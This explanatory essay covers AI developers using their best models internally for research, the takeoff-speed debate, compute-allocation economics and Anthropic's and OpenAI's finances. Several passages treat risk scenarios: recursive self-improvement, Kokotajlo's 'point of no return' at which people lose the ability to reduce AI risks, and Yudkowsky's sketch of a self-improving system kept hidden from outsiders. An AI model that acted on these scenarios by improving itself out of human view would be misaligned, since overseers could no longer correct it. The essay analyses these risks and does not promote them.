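# AI Used Inside AI Companies for AI Research, and Why Economic Statistics May Miss It

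## What would AI progress that economic statistics miss look like?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, can use their newest model to write code, run experiments and prepare training material for the next one. This internal use can begin before any customer has access to the model, and the developer may never sell it. People usually judge a technology's progress by its sales and by economic output, and a model used only by its developer adds little to either. AI capability could therefore rise quickly while company revenues and gross domestic product (GDP) look ordinary. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, starts from the expectation that developers will use the most advanced systems internally first.

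A developer trains a model by running a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on text, code and other material. Inference is running the finished model, whether for a customer or for one of the developer's own researchers. Training and inference both need computing power, or compute, and a developer has a limited amount of it. Research compute goes to training, experiments, producing training material and the developer's own use of its models, while serving compute goes to answering customers. A model is released when customers can first use it, and the release delay is the time between its first wide use inside the company and its release.

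### An example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer sells a model called A. In January it finishes training a better model, B, and gives it to its 2,000 researchers and engineers while continuing to sell A. Through the spring, B writes most of the code for new experiments and monitors training runs overnight. It also writes and grades several million practice problems in math and programming, which are used to train the next model as synthetic data. If five months of work with B produce as much progress as ten months without AI help, the research speed-up is two.

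In June the developer finishes C, and the staff switch to it. In September the developer releases a small, cheap model to customers, trained on B's outputs through a technique called distillation. This model is weaker than B and much weaker than C. By December the next model, D, is ready for the staff. On a capability index, which combines many tests into one score per model, the top score inside the company has risen from 100 to 145 since the start of the year, while the top score among models on sale has risen from 100 to 112. This 33-point difference is the internal–public gap.

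An outside economist would see that this company's subscription income rose slightly from the year before, and that it spent money on salaries, electricity and chips. These figures could all be the same if C and D had turned out no better than A.

GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) adds up consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracts imports, as in its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). To get real GDP, statisticians remove price changes with a price index called a deflator. To avoid counting the same production twice, they don't separately count intermediate inputs, which a business uses up in its own production. An insurer's subscription to an AI model is an intermediate input, so it reaches GDP only through the insurance the company sells. Statisticians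 do count research that a company does for itself as investment, but they value it largely at what it cost.

That cost is small compared with the US economy, which produces roughly $30 trillion of output a year. A research budget of $3 billion is 0.01 percent of that output, and one of $30 billion is 0.1 percent. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) puts the cost of a single training run of a frontier model at nearly $1 billion.

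If a developer doubled a $30 billion research budget, the increase would be smaller than an ordinary correction to GDP. In November 2026, BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent. These rates assume the quarter's pace lasts a full year, so the correction added only about 0.2 percent to output, or some $65 billion a year. *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (The Rio Times, 2026) attributes much of the correction to revised software prices.

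The comparison covers only the cost of research, not its effects. If many firms used the resulting models, output could rise by far more than any research budget. New data centers would also show up in economic statistics as capital spending (money spent on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment), regardless of what the models in them were used for.

### Three separate claims

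Discussions of this scenario tend to merge three claims: that developers use their best models mainly inside their own companies, that revenue from selling AI stays small, and that measured GDP stays near its earlier trend. Each can be true while the other two are false, as a few changes to the example show.

Suppose the developer keeps its best model, D, for its own staff but sells B to half the companies in the country. Its revenue is still $100 billion a year, and its customers still produce noticeably more with B's help.

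Now suppose the company releases every model on the day its training ends. Three rivals do the same, and competition pushes the price down to little more than the cost of electricity and chips. Revenue is small even though the best models are on sale to everyone. Customers get a lot of work done for little money, and GDP may rise as their production grows.

Or suppose it releases its best model immediately, has no serious rival and earns $60 billion. Its customers pay for the model by cutting other software and outside contractors, and they have not yet reorganized their work to produce more. GDP hardly changes, although AI is a big business and nobody is withholding anything. Even before subtracting the canceled spending, $60 billion is only 0.2 percent of US output.

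The claims also require different evidence: release dates and test scores for where the best models are, company accounts for revenue, and national accounts for output. Flat GDP alone is almost no evidence of whether developers are keeping models in-house, because GDP would also be flat in the last of these cases, even if every model were on the market.

The scenario also has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a developer sells almost nothing, is funded by investors or by the profits of another business, and uses nearly all its compute for research. If every leading developer did this, all three claims would tend to be true at once, at least until one of them brought a product to market or their data center construction grew large enough to show up in investment statistics.

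In the weak version, sales continue and may grow fast, but the models that customers can buy trail the ones that staff use. This version requires only the claim about where the best models are. Some lag is routine. AI Frontiers describes the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as each spending months inside the company before release, for reasons including safety testing and refinement. The weak version is therefore a matter of degree, and the size of the gap depends on both the release delay and the pace of progress. If models improve by 15 points a year on some capability index, a four-month delay leaves customers 5 points behind. If internal use doubles that pace, the same delay leaves them 10 points behind, so the gap can widen without any developer changing its release policy.

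### The output-doubling criterion and its critics

The question goes back to a dispute about "takeoff", the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) proposed measuring its speed by economic growth. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, whereas the recent doublings that Christiano lists in *Hyperbolic growth* took around twenty years, or about 3.5 percent a year.

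Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected a slow takeoff. A somewhat worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it earlier, and he thought it would have almost as large an effect. He also argued that anyone who can raise the money to build AI capable of taking over the world could have raised half as much six months earlier, built something weaker, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Internal use weakens the last step of this argument. The weaker system still comes first, but its owner uses it to build the next system and doesn't let anyone else use it. A fair objection to the strong version of this scenario, where nobody else gets access, is that an owner might not give up those profits. Christiano himself gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff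 Speeds*.

Takeoff can also count as fast on this criterion when the technology itself advances steadily. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an online post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part grows much faster than the rest, it remains too small to matter until shortly before it dominates. A reply to the post calculates that takeoff could still count as slow if AI output tripled every year and AI could replace people perfectly, so that total output was human output plus AI output. Total output would first double within a single year when AI output went from 100 percent of human output to 300 percent (two units become four). Over the previous four years, AI output would have risen from about 1 percent of human output to 100 percent, so total output would already have roughly doubled, and a little growth in human output would complete that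 slower doubling.

The result is sensitive to how fast AI output grows. If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only half of human output. By then total output has risen by about 50 percent, well short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast even though the curve is just as smooth. AI output here means what AI contributes to the economy, and a model that works only on its successor contributes next to nothing. Once its developer starts selling it, that contribution could multiply many times within a year. Internal use therefore pushes the result toward "fast" even if capability has grown at a constant rate throughout.

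Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the criterion in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He mainly expected growth to stay around 5 percent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone, with no four-year doubling beforehand. Several of his reasons do not depend on that outcome. He thought research prototypes would be much more advanced than anything on sale. He also thought regulation and slow adoption would limit the effects of the products that were sold. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when design time is no longer the main obstacle.

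Another of his reasons concerns AI that improves AI, which he compared to a nuclear pile. A pile's behavior depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. A tiny improvement in the design can raise this factor from 0.999, where the reaction dies out, to 1.001, where it runs away and produces about 22,000 times the starting number of neutrons after 10,000 rounds.

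One of Yudkowsky's sketches closely resembles the example of models A to D. An early system helps with a dozen experiments inside DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The next generation works on improving itself, and the excited staff give it ten times the computing power while they debate whether to tell anyone outside. He presented this as one possibility among many, to show that small technical steps need not have small effects. The sketch does show this, but it doesn't indicate how likely such a path is. His point about regulation also applies more strongly to vaccines and housing than to software, which a company can often start using the same day.

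Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* had made a more modest case in 2020. He cared about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Certain AI capabilities would bring about that point, and certain capabilities would speed up economic growth, each after some delay. Kokotajlo saw no good reason to assume that the capabilities or the delays were the same in both cases, so GDP could easily be a late signal.

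Two of the routes he listed fit this scenario. In one, "hoarding tech", superpowers in a sort of cold war keep most of the world's best AI research off the market, so output doesn't accelerate even though it could. In the other, research tools improve so quickly that by the time one generation has spread widely enough to lift growth, far more capable successors already exist. He also noted that new capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. One of the systems he imagined costs $10,000 per hour of thought. A developer might pay that for help with a hard research problem, but hardly any employer would pay it for routine office work.

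Kokotajlo cited the European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on such analogies and acknowledged that the point of no return might instead come years after growth speeds up. He thought the market value of leading AI projects was a significantly better measure than GDP, but left the idea for others to explore.

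## Why would a developer use its best model for research instead of selling it?

A developer that keeps a model to itself gives up what customers would have paid to use it, which is a large sum at 2026 prices. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt of data-center power. He also estimates that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. These figures are not audited, but if they are roughly right, a developer should keep a megawatt for research only when it expects the research to be worth more than $50 million.

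### The allocation problem

Suppose a developer has an amount of compute C for the coming year and gives a share s of it to research. Customers pay p for each unit that serves them, so sales bring in p(1−s)C. Research brings in V(sC), the value the developer places on the better models it expects from that much research compute. The total is

p(1−s)C + V(sC)

The chips cost the same in either use, so their cost doesn't affect the choice. When the developer moves one unit of compute from customers to research, it loses p and gains V′(sC), the value of the last unit of research compute. It should keep moving compute to research as long as V′(sC) is larger than p, and stop when the two are equal.

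Treating compute as one pool is a fair simplification. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also warns in the filing that some leased or dedicated equipment may suit its needs poorly, so the pool isn't perfectly interchangeable.

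Suppose a developer has 2,000 megawatts and earns Patel's $50 million on each megawatt it sells. Suppose also that the value of using x megawatts for research, V(x), is $50 billion times the natural logarithm of x, a formula invented for this example. Every doubling of research compute then adds about $35 billion, and the last megawatt is worth $50 billion divided by x. With 500 megawatts in research, the last one is worth $100 million, twice what a customer would pay. With 1,500, it is worth about $33 million, less than a customer would pay. The developer does best with 1,000 megawatts in research, where the last one is worth exactly $50 million, and it sells the other 1,000 for $50 billion.

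Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar balance to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. In his toy model, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and earns $150 billion from the half that serves customers. Patel asked why a developer that expects fast progress wouldn't give research more than half. Amodei answered that the returns are logarithmic. Going from 50 to 70 percent multiplies research compute by only 1.4, and the extra $20 billion might do more good serving customers or paying better engineers. Research also has diminishing returns in Gan's formal model, where its speed rises with the square root of research compute. A developer that started from an even split and gave up all its sales would double its research compute but make research only about 41 percent faster.

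Customers pay more for a better model, and it gets more research done with the same chips. The table shows what happens in the example when the value of selling the model and the value of using it for research rise by different amounts.

| Change | Earned per megawatt sold | Research share | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | 50% | $50 billion |
| Both values rise by half | $75 million | 50% | $75 billion |
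| Research value doubles, price rises by half | $75 million | 67% | $50 billion |
| Research value rises by half, price doubles | $100 million | 38% | $125 billion |
| Research value triples, price rises by half | $75 million | 100% | $0 |

An improvement in the model leads to hoarding only if research gains more from it than customers do. When research gains somewhat more, as in the third row, research compute grows by a third but sales don't change, so revenue alone wouldn't show the shift. Sales stop completely only when research gains much more. In practice the gap would have to be even larger than the last row suggests, because a developer that cuts supply turns away the customers who pay least and keeps those who pay most. In Gan's model, too, the less compute customers have left, the more the next unit is worth to them.

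It isn't obvious which value rises faster. OpenAI argues that better models let customers take on work they couldn't afford before, and that its revenue grows with that use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. But models may improve first at tasks whose answers can be checked quickly, such as making a program run faster. A developer's models could then become much better researchers while becoming only slightly better at what an insurer or a hospital wants to buy, and V would rise faster than p.

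V can also run into limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if AI can do only some parts of research, running more copies of it adds less and less, because people still have to do the rest. A shortage of chips for experiments can have the same effect. They also quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently found this use worth expanding. But the growth was within research compute, probably from a tiny base, and doesn't show that OpenAI took any compute away from customers.

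If Amodei is right, the model is wrong to assume that developers choose s freely. They order compute well in advance, and customer demand then determines how much is left for research. If sales disappoint, the company has plenty of compute for research but loses money. A high research share can therefore mean that the company overestimated demand.

### What exclusive use is worth

A developer can use its best model for research and sell it too, because the same model can run for staff and customers at once. How the developer divides its compute between them therefore doesn't determine which model customers get.

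Staff use may not even take much compute. According to the investing and technology newsletter *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. For 2,000 researchers and 250 working days, that comes to about $300 million a year, or 0.6 percent of the sales in the example above. The true total could be several times higher, since a median doesn't show how much the heaviest users consume. Still, a developer with paying customers can usually serve both them and its own researchers. If it holds the model back for reasons other than safety, it must think there is value in nobody else having it.

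Keeping the new model for internal use costs the developer the difference between what the new model and the old one would earn. If the 1,000 megawatts that serve customers earn $50 million each per year with the new model and $40 million with the old one, a four-month delay in release costs about $3.3 billion. The cost per month probably rises as the delay gets longer. Dylan Patel expects revenue per megawatt to stall or fall when developers don't release their best models, because competing models catch up with the ones on sale.

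In September 2026, two days after OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding product Codex, posted that Astra had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it wasn't generally available. He wrote that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had moved some of its planned releases forward by six months, from mid-2027 to its DevDay event.

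He was in a position to know, but he was also promoting a model that had just gone on sale, and he gave no measurements. He said "some" plans, and plans to ship something at DevDay are presumably about products rather than training the next model. The advantage was also brief, since it ended when OpenAI released the model to customers. OpenAI says in its launch announcement that staff got Astra weeks before customers did, and part of that time went to the safety preparations it describes in a separate post.

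OpenAI may not have given up much by releasing Astra, though. Five days after the launch, it announced a mathematical proof produced with a next-generation model that it called significantly more capable than Astra. The model customers had just received was no longer the company's best. Liberty asks whether the advantage from a private model compounds faster than it spreads to others. If each unreleased model helps build the next one before competitors match the last, releasing a model doesn't close the gap.

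A developer may also want to keep a research tool away from other developers. Anthropic, at least, doesn't seem to put this above revenue. Meta trains its own models and reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Dylan Patel mentions a rumor that Meta at one point accounted for as much as 10 percent of Anthropic's business. Even at that share, refusing to sell to Meta would have cost Anthropic far less revenue than withholding Claude from everyone. A developer that worries about one competitor can refuse to sell to that competitor and keep its other customers. Anthropic did something like this when it cut off access to its top models for Windsurf, which makes software for programmers and competed with Anthropic's own coding product. Alex Kantrowitz brought up the decision when he interviewed Amodei on Big Technology Podcast (2025).

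A developer gains little by refusing to sell to a competitor that can buy from someone else. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a provider that sells AI access to companies it also competes with. The provider has a motive to shut them out, but the motive weakens when they can switch to another provider cheaply. Companies that buy frontier AI are increasingly in that position. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to Astra and $50 per million tokens returned. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) notes that Anthropic charges the same for its Claude Fable models.

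### Selling access or competing with customers

A developer can also profit from keeping a model to itself when it uses the model to enter other markets. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) list internal use as one of four markets for AI, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. They suggest that a developer whose model was good at picking stocks might reasonably use it to trade instead of selling access to it.

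The case for using a model internally instead of selling it is strongest in trading, because a trading advantage shrinks when others share it. Suppose the price of an asset differs by 1 percent between two exchanges, and traders can exploit the difference on $100 million of trades a year. A single trader can make $1 million a year. If a second trader joins and their competition narrows the difference to 0.5 percent, the two share $500,000. A model that finds such opportunities loses value with every copy sold, whereas a model that writes good software can be equally useful to a thousand companies that don't compete with each other.

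Dylan Patel claims that most of the value of AI currently goes to its users. He thinks the trading firm Jane Street makes far more from the models it pays for than Anthropic profits from selling them, and that Meta gains more by using AI to improve its advertising than Anthropic gains from Meta. A developer might therefore want to take over its customers' businesses, but withholding a model from Meta wouldn't give the developer the users and advertisers that Meta's gains depend on.

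The owner of a shopping mall faces a similar choice. The owner could run all the shops and keep their profits, but usually leases them, because a clothing retailer knows more about clothes and can pay more in rent than the owner would earn by running the shop. By the same logic, an AI developer should let a drug company find the drugs and charge it for the model. One reply is that a sufficiently capable model would know as much as any retailer or drug company. A developer can also hire people who know the business. Even so, a new drug has to go through clinical trials, and a new company needs licenses and customers before it has any income.

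Vertical integration (one company developing the model and running the business that uses it) has another disadvantage. In the economic model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a merged company pays no license fee for its own AI, so it has more reason to adapt that AI to the work. But if the merger ties it to that AI, it can't switch when a newcomer's model would be cheaper to adapt. An independent drug company can choose any model on the market.

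Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* proposes a rule for when developers should stop selling access to their best models. A developer with a long lead and at most two competitors should sell access at a high markup. If several developers are level, each should sell products built on its models. A developer with a narrow lead, which is how the article describes OpenAI and Anthropic, may do best to keep its top model to itself and build products that nobody else can build yet. Developers have gone furthest with software products, since they already know how to write and sell software.

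The rule plausibly describes markups, but a narrow lead also doesn't last long. A developer three months ahead has three months to build a product and win customers before others can build the same thing. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have competed with customers' software even though both companies have also sold access to the models behind these products.

### Reasons to sell

Anthropic's filing states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity, so when it moves a megawatt from customers to research, it turns away someone who was ready to pay. That revenue could also have bought compute for later research. At Dylan Patel's prices, a megawatt that earns $50 million this year pays for more than three megawatts next year, so keeping it for research means choosing one megawatt now over three later. That can be sensible if progress is so fast that waiting a year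 means losing a lot, or if compute becomes scarce. Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get most of the world's compute by 2028. At $50 million, the same revenue would buy only one megawatt.

Amodei said that no developer spends all its compute on training because without revenue it couldn't raise money or buy the next year's compute. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for compute and data, which lead to better models. Selling models is therefore partly a way to fund research. The risks of ordering compute early add to the pressure to sell. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's view that even a slight miscalculation in spending could sink the company.

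A developer achieves less by withholding its best model when competitors sell similar ones. If OpenAI had kept Astra in-house, many potential buyers could have bought Fable from Anthropic at the same price, and other developers would still have had a strong model to use in their own research. Competition also lowers p, but Amodei doesn't expect it to eliminate profits, because building frontier models is so expensive that only three or four companies will do it. He compared the industry to cloud computing and to the Cournot model in economics, where a few companies each decide how much to produce and prices stay above cost.

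A model also loses its market quickly. Gertz and Kilcrease write that within a few months of a leading model's release, there is usually a more capable one and a free one of similar quality. How much a developer loses by delaying release depends on how competitors catch up. If they would reach the same level on their own in six months, a four-month delay uses up two thirds of the time in which the model could sell at a high price. If they mostly catch up by studying and copying the released model, the delay postpones that six-month period without shortening it.

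Big Technology adds that withholding top models would probably destroy revenue from the API, the metered service through which other companies' software uses a model. That would be a problem for developers preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea in July 2026, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." He would have good commercial reasons to say so whether or not he meant it, since few companies would build a business on a model they expected to lose.

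### The fast follower

Parker Whitfill, a coauthor of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, has questioned whether using AI to build better AI would give a developer a lasting lead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to build its own GPT-9. It would start that round with the same tool as OpenAI, without having paid for the two earlier rounds of research.

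The objection overlooks how much a competitor would still lack after buying access to GPT-8. It would need the compute to train a frontier model, and it would have to rediscover the training methods and rebuild the data behind GPT-7 and GPT-8, which OpenAI has no reason to publish. GPT-8 could greatly reduce this work without eliminating it. Methods do spread, though. Dwarkesh Patel remarked to Amodei that very few technologies seem to spread as fast as advances in AI algorithms.

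The usual answer to Whitfill is that OpenAI wouldn't release GPT-8. It could instead sell a weaker general model, a model that is strong at only one thing, or finished products made with GPT-8. It could also limit how much any outsider can use GPT-8, which would matter if automated research requires running it in enormous quantities. Suppose the next round of research takes eight months with GPT-8 and ten with GPT-7. Competitors who can use only GPT-7 would fall two months further behind OpenAI in that round.

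This answer turns Whitfill's point into a reason to withhold a model. The more a released model helps competitors, the more its release harms the developer, and the price customers pay doesn't reflect that harm. But the answer works only for a developer that is clearly ahead. If OpenAI withholds GPT-8 while Anthropic sells an equally good model, the follower gets its research tool anyway, and OpenAI has given up revenue without protecting its lead. The same would happen if someone stole GPT-8.

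## Can a developer afford to keep its best models for research?

A developer that stops selling a model still has to pay for chips, electricity and staff. Until October 2026 outsiders knew little about how large these bills were, because the leading developers were either private companies or parts of much larger ones. That month Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. It updated the prospectus during November and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) two days before its shares began trading.

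### What Anthropic spent on research

According to its prospectus, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the compute went to research, but Tom's Hardware worked out a minimum by subtraction in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Free use of Claude accounted for at most $640 million, so at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

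| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Prospectus |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Prospectus |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Prospectus |
| Free use of Claude | Up to $0.12 billion | Up to $0.64 billion | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion | Estimate |

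On these estimates, research's share of Anthropic's compute rose from about 52 percent to 66 percent in the same year that its revenue grew fourteenfold, so the revenue growth was not a sign that the company was moving its compute to customers.

Serving costs rose only 2.3 times. Revenue grew much faster because each dollar spent on serving customers brought in $6.84, up from $1.14 a year earlier. Cheaper inference explains part of the increase. Tom's Hardware also cites the shortage of compute, which limited how much Anthropic could spend on serving customers.

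Because of that shortage, the research cost Anthropic more than the $5.93 billion it paid for the chips. At $6.84 per dollar of compute, the same chips would have earned about $40 billion from customers. That is an upper limit, since Anthropic would have had to sell three and a half times as much output, probably at lower prices. It also needed the research to have models worth selling. Still, this period doesn't fit Amodei's account, in which research gets the compute that customers leave over, because customers wanted more than they could get. Either Anthropic valued the research above the sales it was turning down, or it couldn't move chips from research to customers quickly enough when demand jumped.

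The research figure is little help in judging whether Anthropic kept its best models to itself. It covers both the training of models that Anthropic later sold and the inference its own staff used, and Anthropic doesn't separate the two.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. About $5 billion of that paid for capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. (Operating profit or loss is revenue minus the costs of running the business.) Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that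 compute costs fell from 251 percent of revenue in early 2025 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 percent in the third.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI had a similar split two years earlier. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI spending, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on inference for users. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) puts OpenAI's revenue that year at $3.7 billion. OpenAI therefore spent more on research compute alone than it earned in revenue, and investors covered the difference.

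The gap was larger in 2025. The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for that year public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion, its costs at $34 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in, and close to half of its spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

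OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, which would cover an operating loss of that size for nearly two years. The loss includes costs that use no cash, such as share awards, so it isn't the same as cash spent. At the time, OpenAI expected that from 2029 it would bring in more cash than it spent, and it projected revenue of at least $100 billion for that year. It has since filed its own prospectus confidentially and postponed its listing to 2027, so there are no comparable public accounts for 2026.

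OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills are growing quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is about tripling each year. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in one quarter of 2026.

In 2025 OpenAI was the clearer example of a developer that relied on investors to pay for research its customers didn't cover. By 2026 Anthropic's customers were paying for its research. In the first half of the year, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That came to $10.7 billion, or 1.8 times the cost of its research compute. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it.

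### How long would Anthropic's cash last?

If Anthropic had stopped selling on September 30, 2026, and kept only its research, its reserves could have paid for about 11 years of research compute at the first-half rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments that day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and that compute costs about $12 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* notes that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash at the end of June.

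Anthropic would also have to pay its staff, about 5,300 people according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its first-half accounts give a rough upper limit on that cost. Revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion imply total costs of about $17 billion. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion of that on compute and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, another $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partner fees. That leaves about $5 billion for six months of salaries, share awards, offices and everything else, or about $10 billion a year.

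The first-half rate is also out of date. If two thirds of the third-quarter compute bill went to research, as in the first half, research compute was costing about $26 billion a year by September. Anthropic had also signed contracts for much more compute than it was using. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver all the compute.

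In November Anthropic raised about $79.4 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and another $26 billion from business partners. The table shows how long its money would last with and without these sums if it had no revenue.

| What Anthropic pays for | Cost per year | September cash only ($132 billion) | With the November share sales ($237 billion) |
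|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute at the first-half rate | $12 billion | 11 years | 20 years |
| The same, plus staff and other costs | $22 billion | 6 years | 11 years |
| Research compute at the third-quarter rate | $26 billion | 5 years | 9 years |
| The five largest compute contracts | $103 billion | 15 months | 28 months |

Anthropic could therefore have kept its research going at its 2026 scale for years without any customers, but its research would not have grown while competitors expanded. If its spending on research compute grew fourfold a year from the third-quarter rate, or about 41 percent each quarter, it would reach $9 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and $37 billion in the last quarter of 2027. The September cash would run out in early 2028, and the November money would delay that only until the summer.

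Whether such growth is necessary depends on how much a developer gains from withholding its models. If internal use made its researchers several times more productive, it might stay ahead with far less compute than its competitors. That would be a big risk, though, because even the best researchers need chips to run experiments.

### Contracts that depend on customers

By November 10, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Earlier reports gave totals between $518 billion and $807 billion because they counted different agreements and Anthropic kept signing new ones. Much of the spending is far in the future, with payments extending to 2045, but $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027.

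The five contracts behind the $103 billion estimate differ in how easily Anthropic could get out of them. The yearly amounts below spread each contract evenly over its term, except the SpaceXAI figure, which uses the full monthly rate.

| Supplier | Total | Per year | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | $37 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027 |
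| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | $32 billion | No, except on default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | $16 billion | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | $11 billion | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | $7 billion | Only after a similar breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

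Anthropic's contract with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI costs the most per year and is the easiest to end. Without it, the yearly cost would fall to about $66 billion, and the September cash would last two years instead of 15 months. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon their minimum payments even if it leaves the chips idle. Some smaller contracts are more conditional. The data-center company Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Either side can end $34.9 billion of the supplier Lambda's $41.3 billion contract if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on the building in time.

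A figure from September gives a lower estimate of the fixed part of Anthropic's planned spending. Reuters had seen an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, which planned at least $518 billion in spending over a decade. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports, citing Reuters, that Anthropic couldn't cancel about 80 percent of this, or would owe it regardless of use. That is about $41 billion a year, which Anthropic's September cash would cover for about three years. Anthropic has signed more contracts since then, so three years is probably too long.

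The actual payments start below $103 billion and rise. Anthropic expects about $447.5 billion of its commitments to come due before the end of 2030, with $70.7 billion due in the first year and an average of $116 billion a year after that. On this schedule, with no revenue, the September cash would last about 18 months, until the spring of 2028.

A developer that planned to give up its customers would be unlikely to sign contracts like these. It could use the chips for research, and the five largest contracts would pay for almost nine times as much research compute as Anthropic used in the first half of 2026. But it couldn't pay for the chips without sales. Anthropic would need about $140 billion a year in revenue to cover these contracts and $10 billion of other costs, assuming partner fees and marketing stayed at their first-half share of revenue. In the third quarter, its revenue was running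 at $68 billion a year.

Two more quarters of growth at the third-quarter pace of 47 percent would be enough. But growth had already slowed from around 150 percent the quarter before, and Anthropic told investors to expect it to slow further. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be close to saturation, in which case the company could struggle to meet its commitments. Amodei warned that a miscalculation could sink the company even if revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold.

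### The cost of holding back one model

Withholding only the newest model costs much less than giving up all sales. In the earlier example of a developer selling 1,000 megawatts of compute, delaying the newest model's release by four months cost about $3.3 billion. Anthropic had 40 times that much cash in September.

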